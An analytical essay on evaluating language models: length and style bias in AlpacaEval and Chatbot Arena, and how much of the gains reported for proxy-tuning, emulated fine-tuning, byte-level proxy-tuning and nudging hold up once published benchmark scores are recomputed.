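| System | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
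|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (reference) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 |
| Samba-CoE, best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| Samba-CoE, single answer | 1,469 | 21.8 | 27.6 |

The Snorkel system led Claude 3 Opus by 6 points before the length correction and trailed it by 10 points afterwards. This change alone doesn't show that best-of-16 was responsible, since the system may have written long answers even without it, and the published extract of the leaderboard doesn't include the system's single-answer version.

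It includes both versions of Samba-CoE, which allows a much better test. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the raw win rate by 5.2 points and the length-controlled one by 3.9, so length explains about a quarter of the gain. The chosen answers were only 7% longer on average. The remaining 3.9 points are a gain in the judge's preference, which could come from better content, but also from formatting or a more agreeable tone if whatever scored the 16 answers favored the same features as the judge.

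### When length carries information

Setting the length term to zero makes sense if length affects the verdict but not how useful the answer is. For many requests, length affects both. A week's travel plan that covers all seven days is more useful than one that covers three, and it has to be longer. Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption.

Hu and colleagues propose dividing an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and they treat it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. They estimate it using a measure of entropy, which roughly captures how varied the content is.

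To test desirability and information mass separately, they had GPT-4 answer the instructions under different prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. First they kept information mass about the same and lowered desirability, for example by asking for biased, illogical or toxic answers. These lost to the ordinary answers more often than they won. So did answers that repeated the ordinary text three times, and long answers full of unrelated details. Then they varied information mass without asking for a change in desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

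In these experiments, extra length helped an answer only when it added relevant content. This agrees with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o had no clear preference for padded answers under a plain prompt, though it may not hold for judges such as Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly preferred them. It also means that correcting for length will sometimes penalise content. But length and desirability are not separated as cleanly as the definitions suggest. Desirability is supposed to be independent of length, yet Hu and colleagues count the loss from repeating a text three times as a loss of desirability, even though repetition changes only the text's length.

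Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference answer instead of correcting the score afterwards. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. If the system's answer has 450 words, the judge compares it with the reference in the 400 to 600 band. Hu and colleagues collected human verdicts on answers GPT-4 wrote under three prompts, using both the original pairs and the length-matched ones. The third, which they call Quality Enhancement, asks for a richly detailed answer in which every part is relevant and logical.

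| Prompt | People, original pairs | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched pairs | Judge, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate what would happen if the responses were equally long, so human verdicts on length-matched pairs are a better standard for it than verdicts on the original pairs. It differs from the matched-pair verdicts by 5.7 points on average, compared with 11.6 for the raw win rate. Length control therefore brings the score closer to what it is meant to estimate, although the match is imperfect because AdapAlpaca's references are different texts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled score has inherent problems, but they base this on the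 original pairs, where it differs from the human verdicts by 16.4 points on average and the raw win rate by only 4.3.

The largest remaining error is for Quality Enhancement. People preferred its answers 58.9% of the time even at similar length, but its length-controlled score is 49.4%, slightly below parity. The control seems to have removed a real improvement of about 9 points along with the effect of length. For the concise answers, the controlled score is about 6 points too high. A combination that gives fuller answers than its baseline could therefore get a lower controlled score than it should.

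AdapAlpaca's judge is within about 1 point of the human verdicts on matched pairs for all three prompts. (Two of the differences Hu and colleagues report don't match their own win rates, but the recomputed average, 0.95, is close to their 0.99.) The method also has weaknesses. A 210-word answer and a 390-word reference fall into the same band, so the lengths can still differ by almost a factor of two. GPT-4 both writes the references and judges them. And when a system gives a 900-word answer to a simple question, the judge compares it with a 900-word reference that may be just as bloated, in which case the system would lose nothing for writing far too much.

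Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check how much of the gain from DPO, or direct preference optimisation, comes from length. DPO tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and tends to make its answers longer. It increased the average answer length of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, by 39 to 45%. The gain in win rate fell from 4.7 points on AlpacaEval to 3.2 on AdapAlpaca for the 7B model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model, and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model, so 68 to 84% of it remained after length matching. But the models also start from higher scores on AdapAlpaca, so each point is a smaller relative improvement. Measured in log-odds, the scale that the logistic regression uses, only 53 to 67% of the gain remained.

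### Choosing the length that scores best

Even with length control, a developer can improve the score by choosing the right response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct tuned to obey word limits. Changing the limit, without changing the model's weights, moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. That 6-point range is about the difference between the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model. In a more drastic failure, a constant answer unrelated to the prompt has reached a very high length-controlled win rate.

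The word-limit study argues that many requests have no correct length. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The study therefore adds a word limit to each prompt, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise the judge, which isn't shown the limit, compares it with that shortest answer.

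Counting every answer over the length limit as a loss removes the incentive to write more, but the score then depends on both answer quality and compliance with the limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 46.1% of prompts and won 29.9% overall, behind Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo must therefore have won about 55% of comparisons and Llama about 43%. These rates put GPT-4 Turbo ahead, but they are only a rough comparison because the two models kept to the limit on different prompts. Judging which model answers better requires both the overall win rate and the share of answers over the limit.

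### Formatting, tone and related models

The AlpacaEval regression has no term for headings, bullet points, friendliness or confidence, so it removes their effect only to the extent that they vary with length. If a guidance model leads a base model to answer in tidy lists without writing more, the full benefit of that formatting remains in the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers could add terms for such features to the regression.

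The judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. Nguyen and colleagues, citing AlpacaEval's developers, warn that length-controlled scores may favour models tuned on GPT-4's output. They had both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus judge their models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. A model tuned on GPT-4's answers had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 17.0% with Claude. A model tuned on ordinary web text scored 15.9% and 18.4%, so the ranking of the two models reversed. But two models tuned on text that GPT-4 had not written also scored slightly lower with Claude, and differences of 1 or 2 points are close to the noise. The results are consistent with a small bias towards related models but don't establish one.

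Dubois and colleagues found that three judges ranked five models in the same order. Claude 3 Opus even preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. But the scores varied widely by judge. Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% when it judged its own answers, while an older GPT-4 won 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 20.5% with Claude. Such shifts hardly matter for ranking very different models, but they matter a lot for a claimed gain of a few points, especially if the guidance model learned its style from the judge's family.

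### Style control in Arena

Chatbot Arena has a similar problem with human voters. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that ran Arena, describes a correction for both length and formatting. Arena already computed its ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression in which each model has one strength coefficient and the probability of a win depends on the difference between the two models' coefficients. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The ranking then uses only the strength coefficients.

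Arena's style terms use relative differences, (A − B)/(A + B), which the regression then normalises. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get 0.02 before normalisation and answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, whereas AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two differences as the same. Arena also estimates one set of style coefficients for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each. A shared coefficient makes it easier to correct the score of a model whose answers are always long, because votes on other models help to estimate the effect of length, but it assumes that voters respond to length in the same way for every model.

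Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A study that corrects only for formatting would therefore attribute some of the effect of length to lists. Correcting only for length is also incomplete, as the ranks of individual models show.

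| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone moves Claude 3 Opus up two places on Arena's leaderboard and GPT-4o-mini down two. Controlling for both length and formatting moves Claude 3 Opus up six places in total and GPT-4o-mini down five. If LLM judges reward formatting at least as much as Arena's voters do, as Soumik's experiments suggest, AlpacaEval's length correction leaves a substantial effect of style in the scores.

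LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and gives an example of how it could go wrong. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard question produces a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. The regression will then attribute to length some of the improvement that came from the reasoning. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the two effects.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) used AlpacaEval to compare eight ways of tuning a model with half a billion parameters, scoring each against the benchmark's older reference, text-davinci-003. Six of the eight methods looked like improvements by raw win rate, scoring above the original model's 32.9%. Only one raised the length-controlled win rate, from 16.4% to 17.1%, and that gain could easily be chance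 because each score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

The GPT-4 Turbo reference is also dated. In the word-limit study, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5%, so a leading model passed the reference within months of GPT-4 Turbo's release. As systems improve, their win rates approach 100%, so a real difference between two of them produces a smaller gap in win rate. AlpacaEval 2.0 can still be useful for weaker systems, and the papers on weak-to-strong search and Mixture-of-Agents, two methods discussed later, report gains on it.

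LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends Arena's style controls to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of emotional tone, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that also controls for style. In 2026 Arena was still maintaining a style-controlled text ranking, though it was not always up to date. The Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the published data, and a staff member added it by hand.

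According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons between two models partway through. These votes had two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry regression. In June it launched a separate ranking for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. This ranking uses votes and other signals, such as file downloads and repeated attempts.

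## Proxy-tuning: win rates, arithmetic and trivia compared

Proxy-tuning steers a large base model with the difference between a small tuned model and the same small model before tuning. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that it closed 88% of the gap between the base version of Llama-2-70B and the chat version that Meta had tuned directly. The small tuned model, which has 7B parameters, closes most of that gap on its own. But the combination also beat the small tuned model on arithmetic and trivia, which a change of tone can't easily explain.

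### The equation and a three-token example

At each step, all three models read the text so far and give every token in their shared vocabulary a logit. Proxy-tuning adds two of the logits and subtracts the third:

p(next token) = softmax(s_large + s_tuned − s_untuned).

Here s_large comes from the large base model, s_tuned from the guidance model and s_untuned from the guidance model's untuned version. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, described the same arithmetic and illustrated it with a question about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The large base model knows the city but tends to answer with the year. The small tuned model knows that the answer should be a city but not which one. With invented logits, the sum works like this:

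| Next token | Large base | Small tuned | Small untuned | Combined logit | Probability, large base alone | Probability, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 71% | 4% |
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 26% | 84% |
| Beijing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4% | 11% |

Tuning lowered the small model's logit for the year by 3 and raised its logit for each city by 1. Since both cities gain the same amount, the choice between them depends entirely on the large model. In this ideal case, the small models affect only the form of the answer, and the fact comes from the large model. If tuning had raised the logit for Beijing more than the logit for the other city, the sum would include that mistake.

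The same sum can be written as s_tuned + (s_large − s_untuned), which is the guidance model plus whatever a larger base model adds to a smaller one. This grouping makes the guidance model alone the obvious baseline.

Proxy-tuning leaves most of the base model's token choices unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the most probable token at 17.3% of positions on open-ended requests and 13.5% on arithmetic, mostly near the start of an answer. Applying proxy-tuning to only the first few tokens didn't work well, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

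### Recomputing the gap closed

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used the 7B chat version of Llama 2 as the guidance model. They tested on AlpacaFarm (805 open-ended requests), GSM8K (1,319 arithmetic word problems), ToxiGen, and TruthfulQA (817 misleading questions, used both as multiple choice and with free answers). A lower score is better on ToxiGen and a higher one on the rest.

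| System | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM8K | ToxiGen, % toxic | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base model alone | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| Combination | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat model (tuned directly) | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

On AlpacaFarm, the combination gains 84.3 points over the base model and direct tuning gains 86.7, so the combination closes 97% of the gap. The 7B chat model alone gains 78.8 points, which closes 91%. It is more informative to measure the combination's gain from the 7B chat model towards the directly tuned 70B model. The combination closes 5.5 of the 7.9 points between them, or 70%.

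| Test | Gap closed by combination | Gap closed by 7B chat model | Progress from 7B to tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 97% | 91% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 53% | 32% | 31% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | 121% | 107% | undefined |
| Average | 87% | 76% | |

The combination's average, calculated from the published scores, is 87.3%, slightly below the 88.1% that Liu and colleagues report. The 7B chat model averages 76% on the same measure. With a 13B base model the two are closer, at 92% for the combination and 87% for the chat model.

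The average is high because it weights every test equally, including those that reveal little about the combination. ToxiGen contributes 100%, but the small model also scores a perfect 0% there. The free-answer version of TruthfulQA contributes 121%, which offsets much of the shortfall on GSM8K. But the directly tuned 70B model did worse than the directly tuned 7B model on this version of TruthfulQA, so there was no gap between those two models for the combination to close. Without ToxiGen and free-answer TruthfulQA, the average over the remaining three tests is 72%.

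The share of the gap closed also depends on the base model's score, which is very low with a bare prompt. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt would make the comparison fairer. If they raised the base model's AlpacaFarm score from 3.7% to 50%, the 7B chat model would close 80% of the gap instead of 91%, and the combination 94% instead of 97%. The combination would still cover 70% of the distance from the 7B chat model to the tuned large one, because that figure doesn't depend on the base model's score.

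That 70% is imprecise. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 5.5-point gain over the 7B chat model has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gain is probably real but could be half as large. The combination's 2.4-point deficit against the tuned 70B model could be due to chance. With the 13B base model, the combination beat the 7B chat model by only 0.9 points on AlpacaFarm, which could easily be due to chance.

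### How GPT-4 judged AlpacaFarm

Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval's software to score answers to AlpacaFarm's prompts. GPT-4-0314 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, the weak reference model used in the older version of AlpacaEval.

 

The scores are raw win rates, and Liu and colleagues don't mention controlling for answer length. Each system could write up to 2,048 tokens, with no special stop sequence to end an answer early.

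These conditions put the base model at a disadvantage, because it received the bare question while the chat model received the question inside the markers it had seen in tuning. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 13B base model repeated the question followed by "Yahoo Answers" until it reached the length limit. The combination gave a numbered list that included Hugh Jackman and Audra McDonald. A judge is right to prefer the list, but the base model's score shows mainly that it didn't behave like an assistant.

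The 5.5-point gain over the 7B chat model is less vulnerable to such effects because the two systems write in the same style, though length bias could explain some of the gain if the combination's answers were longer. The weak reference also makes the differences between the three tuned systems look smaller, but this matters little here because the combination closes 64% of the gap between the 7B model and the tuned 70B model on the log-odds scale, compared with 70% in raw win rates.

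### Arithmetic and trivia

On GSM8K, some of the gain over the base model comes from writing out the steps. In one problem, a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. The 13B base model answered "$16" with no working, while the combination showed the subtraction and correctly answered $18. But the 7B chat model also writes out its steps, and the 70B combination beat it by 9 points, about five times the standard error. Format can't easily explain that gain, so the large model probably contributed some arithmetic ability. The combination still fell almost 20 points short of direct tuning.

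Liu and colleagues also tuned 7B models on the training questions of GSM8K and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and used each to steer the 70B base model. They compared the results with full tuning and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

| System | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base model alone | 45.2 | 9.6 |
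| 7B task-tuned model alone | 55.8 | 40.6 |
| Combination | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B model, full tuning | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| 70B model, LoRA | 75.3 | 63.0 |

The TriviaQA result is good evidence of a real gain. The 7B model had already learned the short answer format that scores well under exact matching, so the combination's extra 6.9 points most likely come from facts stored in the 70B model but not in the 7B model. The test has more than 11,000 questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The combination closes 95% of the gap between the 7B model and full tuning on TriviaQA, and 49% on GSM8K.

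Full tuning is a weak point of comparison on TriviaQA, because LoRA scored 12 points higher. Proxy-tuning achieved only 35% of LoRA's gain over the untuned model. Its 6.9-point gain still stands, but the comparison undermines the claim that proxy-tuning nearly matches what tuning the large model can achieve. However, LoRA requires access to the model's weights, and training the 70B model this way took about 15 times as long as tuning the 7B model.

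The gain also depends on the size of the base model. With a 13B base, the combination scored 55.9% on TriviaQA, against 55.8% for the 7B model alone. The combination is worth running only if the larger model contains substantially more knowledge than the small one.

### Truthfulness, code and recent news

On TruthfulQA with open-ended answers, the combination beat direct tuning by 5.5 points. Two trained classifiers scored the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. They rated 92.3% of the combination's answers truthful, compared with 85.8% of the tuned 70B model's, and rated about the same share informative (92.8% and 93.8%). Liu and colleagues suggest that tuning a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge and that steering preserves it.

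The multiple-choice results count against this explanation. If steering preserved more knowledge, one would expect it to help there too, but the directly tuned model beat the combination by 9 points on the same questions when models answered with only a letter. In free answers, the tokens that proxy-tuning promoted most appear in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide", which suggests that part of its advantage comes from caution. Liu and colleagues also multiplied the difference between the small models by a weight. Truthfulness kept rising as the weight increased, but informativeness peaked at a weight of 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering makes the model decline more questions.

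On code, the 70B combination did little better than the 13B one described earlier. It solved 70.7% of CodexEval problems, against 68.9% for the 7B code model alone and 89.2% for the 70B model tuned on code. On DS-1000 it scored 50.6%, below the 7B model's 53.6%. Both differences from the 7B model are within the noise. Liu and colleagues ran only 200 of the 1,000 DS-1000 problems, so even the 13B combination's 11-point deficit there is about twice its standard error. They suggest that larger-scale general pretraining adds little to a small model that has already specialised.

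In a test with GPT-3.5, proxy-tuning did better than the best single component. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on news articles retrieved for a set of questions about recent events, then used it to adjust GPT-3.5's probabilities for the four answer letters. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the 7B model alone scored only 37.2%. The rise is statistically significant, and tone cannot explain it because the systems only chose letters. But the articles had been selected for those same questions, which made the test more favourable than ordinary use.

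### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to find out what each stage of training contributes. They treat tuning as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. On this view, one can write any tuned model as

π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)), with r(x, y) = log[π_tuned(y|x) / π_base(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is an implicit reward, positive for answers that tuning made more likely. Emulated fine-tuning takes the reward from models of one size and the base probabilities from a model of another. In logarithms this is the proxy-tuning sum, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. The formula strictly applies to whole answers, but nobody can normalise over every possible answer, so the method normalises at each token and the result is an approximation.

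In the conference version, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. One combination applied a small model's tuning to a large base model, as proxy-tuning does, and the other applied a large model's tuning to a small base model. The scale runs from 0 (the small tuned model) to 1 (the large tuned model), so it already measures progress from the guidance model.

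| Combination | Helpfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Large base model, small-scale tuning | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Small base model, large-scale tuning | 0.73 | 0.31 |

A larger base model mostly improved factuality, and larger-scale tuning mostly improved helpfulness. The first pattern held in all six pairings of model family and question set. The published figure of 0.31 is too high, however. The six results behind it average −0.35, and two of them, both for Falcon, are −2.39 and −1.53. The published figure matches an average that counts the negative results as zero. Mitchell and colleagues ran the largest Falcon model at reduced numerical precision in that condition, which may have hurt its performance.

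For Llama 2, the first combination uses the same models as Liu and colleagues' main experiment. It closed 31% and 40% of the gap in helpfulness on the two question sets, compared with 70% of the gap in AlpacaFarm win rate. The prompts and sampling differed, and the 70% figure is noisy, but how GPT-4 judged the answers may also have mattered. Mitchell and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each answer separately by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, and warned it that longer responses are not necessarily better.

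For factuality, GPT-4 counted the errors in each answer without a reference to check against. This method favours short answers, which have fewer chances to contain a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on 100 answers, but only on whether each answer contained any error. The two agreed 61% of the time, not far above chance. The researchers then examined 30 disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77%. GPT-4 was probably more accurate than hurried crowd workers, but this comparison doesn't establish that its error counts are reliable.

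On their coding test, the combination should be compared with the large base model, rather than the small chat model as on AlpacaFarm, because here the large base model is the stronger component. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the 7B chat model solved 12.8%, the 70B base model 20.7%, the combination 22.0% and the 70B chat model 28.0%. The combination solved two more problems than the 70B base model. Giving more weight to the difference between the large and small base models raised the combination's score to 25.6%, and this score is the basis for a claim that it closes 84% of the gap between the two chat models. The 70B base model closes 52% of that gap on its own, and the 84% comes from the best of three weights, all scored on the same problems.

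Choosing the weight after seeing the scores can add a point or two. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which applies the same arithmetic to visual reasoning, tried 15 weights with one 7B guidance model. The best scored 40.3% and 57.2% on two visual mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% and 55.1% in the main results.

### Later results and byte-level proxy-tuning

Later work has used logit arithmetic to transfer long step-by-step reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) steers a 32B model with a 1.5B reasoning model and reports a 21.5% relative improvement over the 32B model alone across six benchmarks. That figure doesn't show how much the combination gains over the small reasoning model.

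Ordinary proxy-tuning requires a shared vocabulary, which rules out most pairs of models from different developers. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, remove this restriction by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. The method finds the token sequences that fit the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next and adds up the probabilities in each group. Every model's probabilities then cover the same set of bytes, so the usual proxy-tuning sum applies.

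OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a small tuned model from another family, steered the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and each component was scored alone. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo2-1B-Instruct | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
| MMLU | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

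Hayase and colleagues write that the combination consistently outperforms both the base model and the small tuned one, but on AlpacaEval it only ties with the small one. A comparison with the base model alone would have shown a gain of almost 33 points, all of which the 1B model achieves alone. The other two tests, which have checkable answers, show large gains from adding the larger model, so the judge's win rate didn't reflect a real improvement in these models.

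The MMLU gain over the base model is probably inflated. The base model received no worked examples and scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its errors may reflect trouble with the answer format rather than missing knowledge. The combination's 24-point lead over the 1B model is stronger evidence of a real gain, but with a better prompt the base model might have answered many of the same questions correctly on its own.

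GSM8K is the fairest of the three tests because every system was given five worked examples, so the base model's score could reflect its ability. The base model was the best single component, and the combination still beat it by 21 points. Hayase and colleagues don't include a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so we don't know how much of the gap between the base and tuned models the combination closes. We also don't know how a single model would do with the same compute.

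## Nudging: zero-shot benchmarks that penalise the base model's format

Nudging is a form of token insertion in which a small tuned model adds occasional words to a large base model's answer. Fei and colleagues report that it raises the base model Gemma-2-27b's GSM8K score from 6.7% to 74.6%. But the same model scores 74.0% without nudging when the prompt contains five worked examples, so nearly all of that gain could come from getting the model to show arithmetic it could already do. Nudging's gain over the small tuned model is smaller but more reliable.

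### How nudging inserts words

Whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a fixed threshold, the small tuned model reads the question and the answer so far and writes up to 16 tokens. If the small model ends the answer within those tokens, the method keeps all of them and stops, so the small model also determines when the answer is finished. Otherwise, the method keeps only the first word, and the base model continues from there.

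Fei and colleagues insert whole words because the base model can extend a fragment into a different word. On arithmetic questions, the small Llama-2 model usually opened with "Sure", which the base model turned into "Surely", and the answers tended to get worse. To limit repetition, the method also discards a long stretch of base-model text that already appears in the answer, and it stops if the small model supplies the same word three times in a row.

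Fei and colleagues based the threshold on an analysis of positions where tuning changed the model's choice, meaning that the tuned model's preferred token was not among its base model's top three. More than 80% of these positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, compared with only 11% of all positions. In the main experiments they used 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo, because those values gave the best results. This selection probably matters little, since scores on three tests were fairly stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

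On most tests the small model supplies about 10% of the tokens, mainly formatting and transition words such as "Great", "1." and "Here". On the basketball question from the first section, which asks how many players did not get a callback, Llama-2-70b alone answers 21 without showing any working. With nudging, Llama-2-13b-chat opens with "Sure, I'd" and the base model continues politely, then writes that it isn't sure it understands. The small model inserts "So, let's", and the base model works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17. The inserted words contain no arithmetic, but they get the base model to reason before it answers.

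*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) suggests why a few early words could have such a large effect. Yang measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Base models begin with many plausible continuations, while tuning concentrates the probability on a few of them early in the answer. In both base and tuned models, the range narrows as the model continues its own text. An opening such as "So, let's" might therefore start a base model on text it can continue without much further help. The choice of words presumably matters, because when Yang replaced the start of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped before falling again. A narrower range also makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

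The threshold can't distinguish a base model that is unsure how to phrase something from one that is unsure of a fact. In one OLMo sample, the question is whether it is plausible that Max Scherzer, a baseball pitcher, scored in extra time in the World Cup. The inserted words appear to include "implausible", which is the answer. The small model may therefore affect more than style even when it inserts a low share of the tokens.

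Insertions can also make an answer worse. When asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Llama-2-70b alone wrote "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" before it began repeating itself. The nudged version said it would write such a sentence, then wrote "You are a helpful assistant", a line from the prompt.

### What the base model does with a bare prompt

For the standard benchmarks, Fei and colleagues asked every system to answer by walking through the reasoning steps, then gave the question. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. They scored arithmetic by the last number in the response, and on the other tests they used GPT-4o to compare the response with a stored answer.

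In one GSM8K problem, Richard, Jerry and Robert share 60 cherries. Robert has 30, which is 10 more than Richard, and the question is how many more Robert has than Jerry. Gemma-2-27b first wrote a list of eight questions, then repeated the list with answers. It correctly gave Richard 20 cherries and set up the equation for Jerry's share, but broke off just before solving it, apparently at the length limit. The last number in the response was 60, so it counted as wrong. The nudged version opened with "Here's how to solve the problem" and reached the correct answer, 20, in a few lines.

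Other responses were further from an answer. On a simple subtraction problem, Gemma-2-27b wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and continued to Step 86. On an MMLU question asking which of four people is an entrepreneur, it extended the list of options past D with Richard Branson, Steve Jobs and dozens of others. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it doesn't answer the question. The model scored 17.7% on MMLU with this prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing.

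With the bare prompt, the base models rank in an implausible order. Gemma-2-27b averages 12.4% over the eleven standard tests, while Llama-2-70b averages 33.8% and OLMo-7b, about a quarter the size of Gemma-2-27b, averages 28.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-27b beats Llama-2-70b on both GSM8K and MMLU.

### The same base models with better prompts

One of two better-prompted baselines for these models is the developer's published few-shot score, for which the prompt includes several solved questions from the same test. Google's *Model Page* for Gemma gives scores with five examples on both GSM8K and MMLU. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used eight examples for GSM8K and five for MMLU.

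The other baseline is in-context alignment, which uses a general prompt to make a base model behave like an assistant. Lin and colleagues, whose token-by-token comparison came up earlier, proposed a version called URIAL. It uses the same prompt for every task, made up of a short set of rules and three questions with answers. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) prints a version whose questions are one about renewable energy, an arithmetic word problem and one about deep-frying a turkey. Fei and colleagues ran URIAL on the same tests as nudging, but they may have used a different version from the printed one.

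| System | Gemma-2, GSM8K | Gemma-2, MMLU | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model, bare prompt | 6.7 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| Small tuned model alone | 63.8 | 57.5 | 25.5 | 40.9 |
| Nudging | 74.6 | 66.8 | 46.2 | 57.4 |
| Large base model, URIAL prompt | 70.2 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 63.9 |
| Large base model, published few-shot | 74.0 | 75.2 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| Large model, tuned directly | 85.4 | 75.1 | 48.5 | 57.4 |

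On GSM8K, nudging adds 67.9 points to Gemma's bare-prompt score, and five worked examples add 67.3. In the other three columns, the worked examples add 8 to 12 points more than nudging does. Better elicitation of the base model can therefore account for all or very nearly all of the gain on these two tests.

The few-shot scores are not strictly comparable with the nudged ones, so differences of 2 or 3 points between them mean little. The few-shot prompts for GSM8K include solved questions, which show the model how to reason and lay out its answers to such problems, while nudging uses no examples. On MMLU, Google counts the model's single top choice, whereas Fei and colleagues had their systems write out their reasoning for GPT-4o to check. The developers also used their own evaluation software, and Fei and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from each large test.

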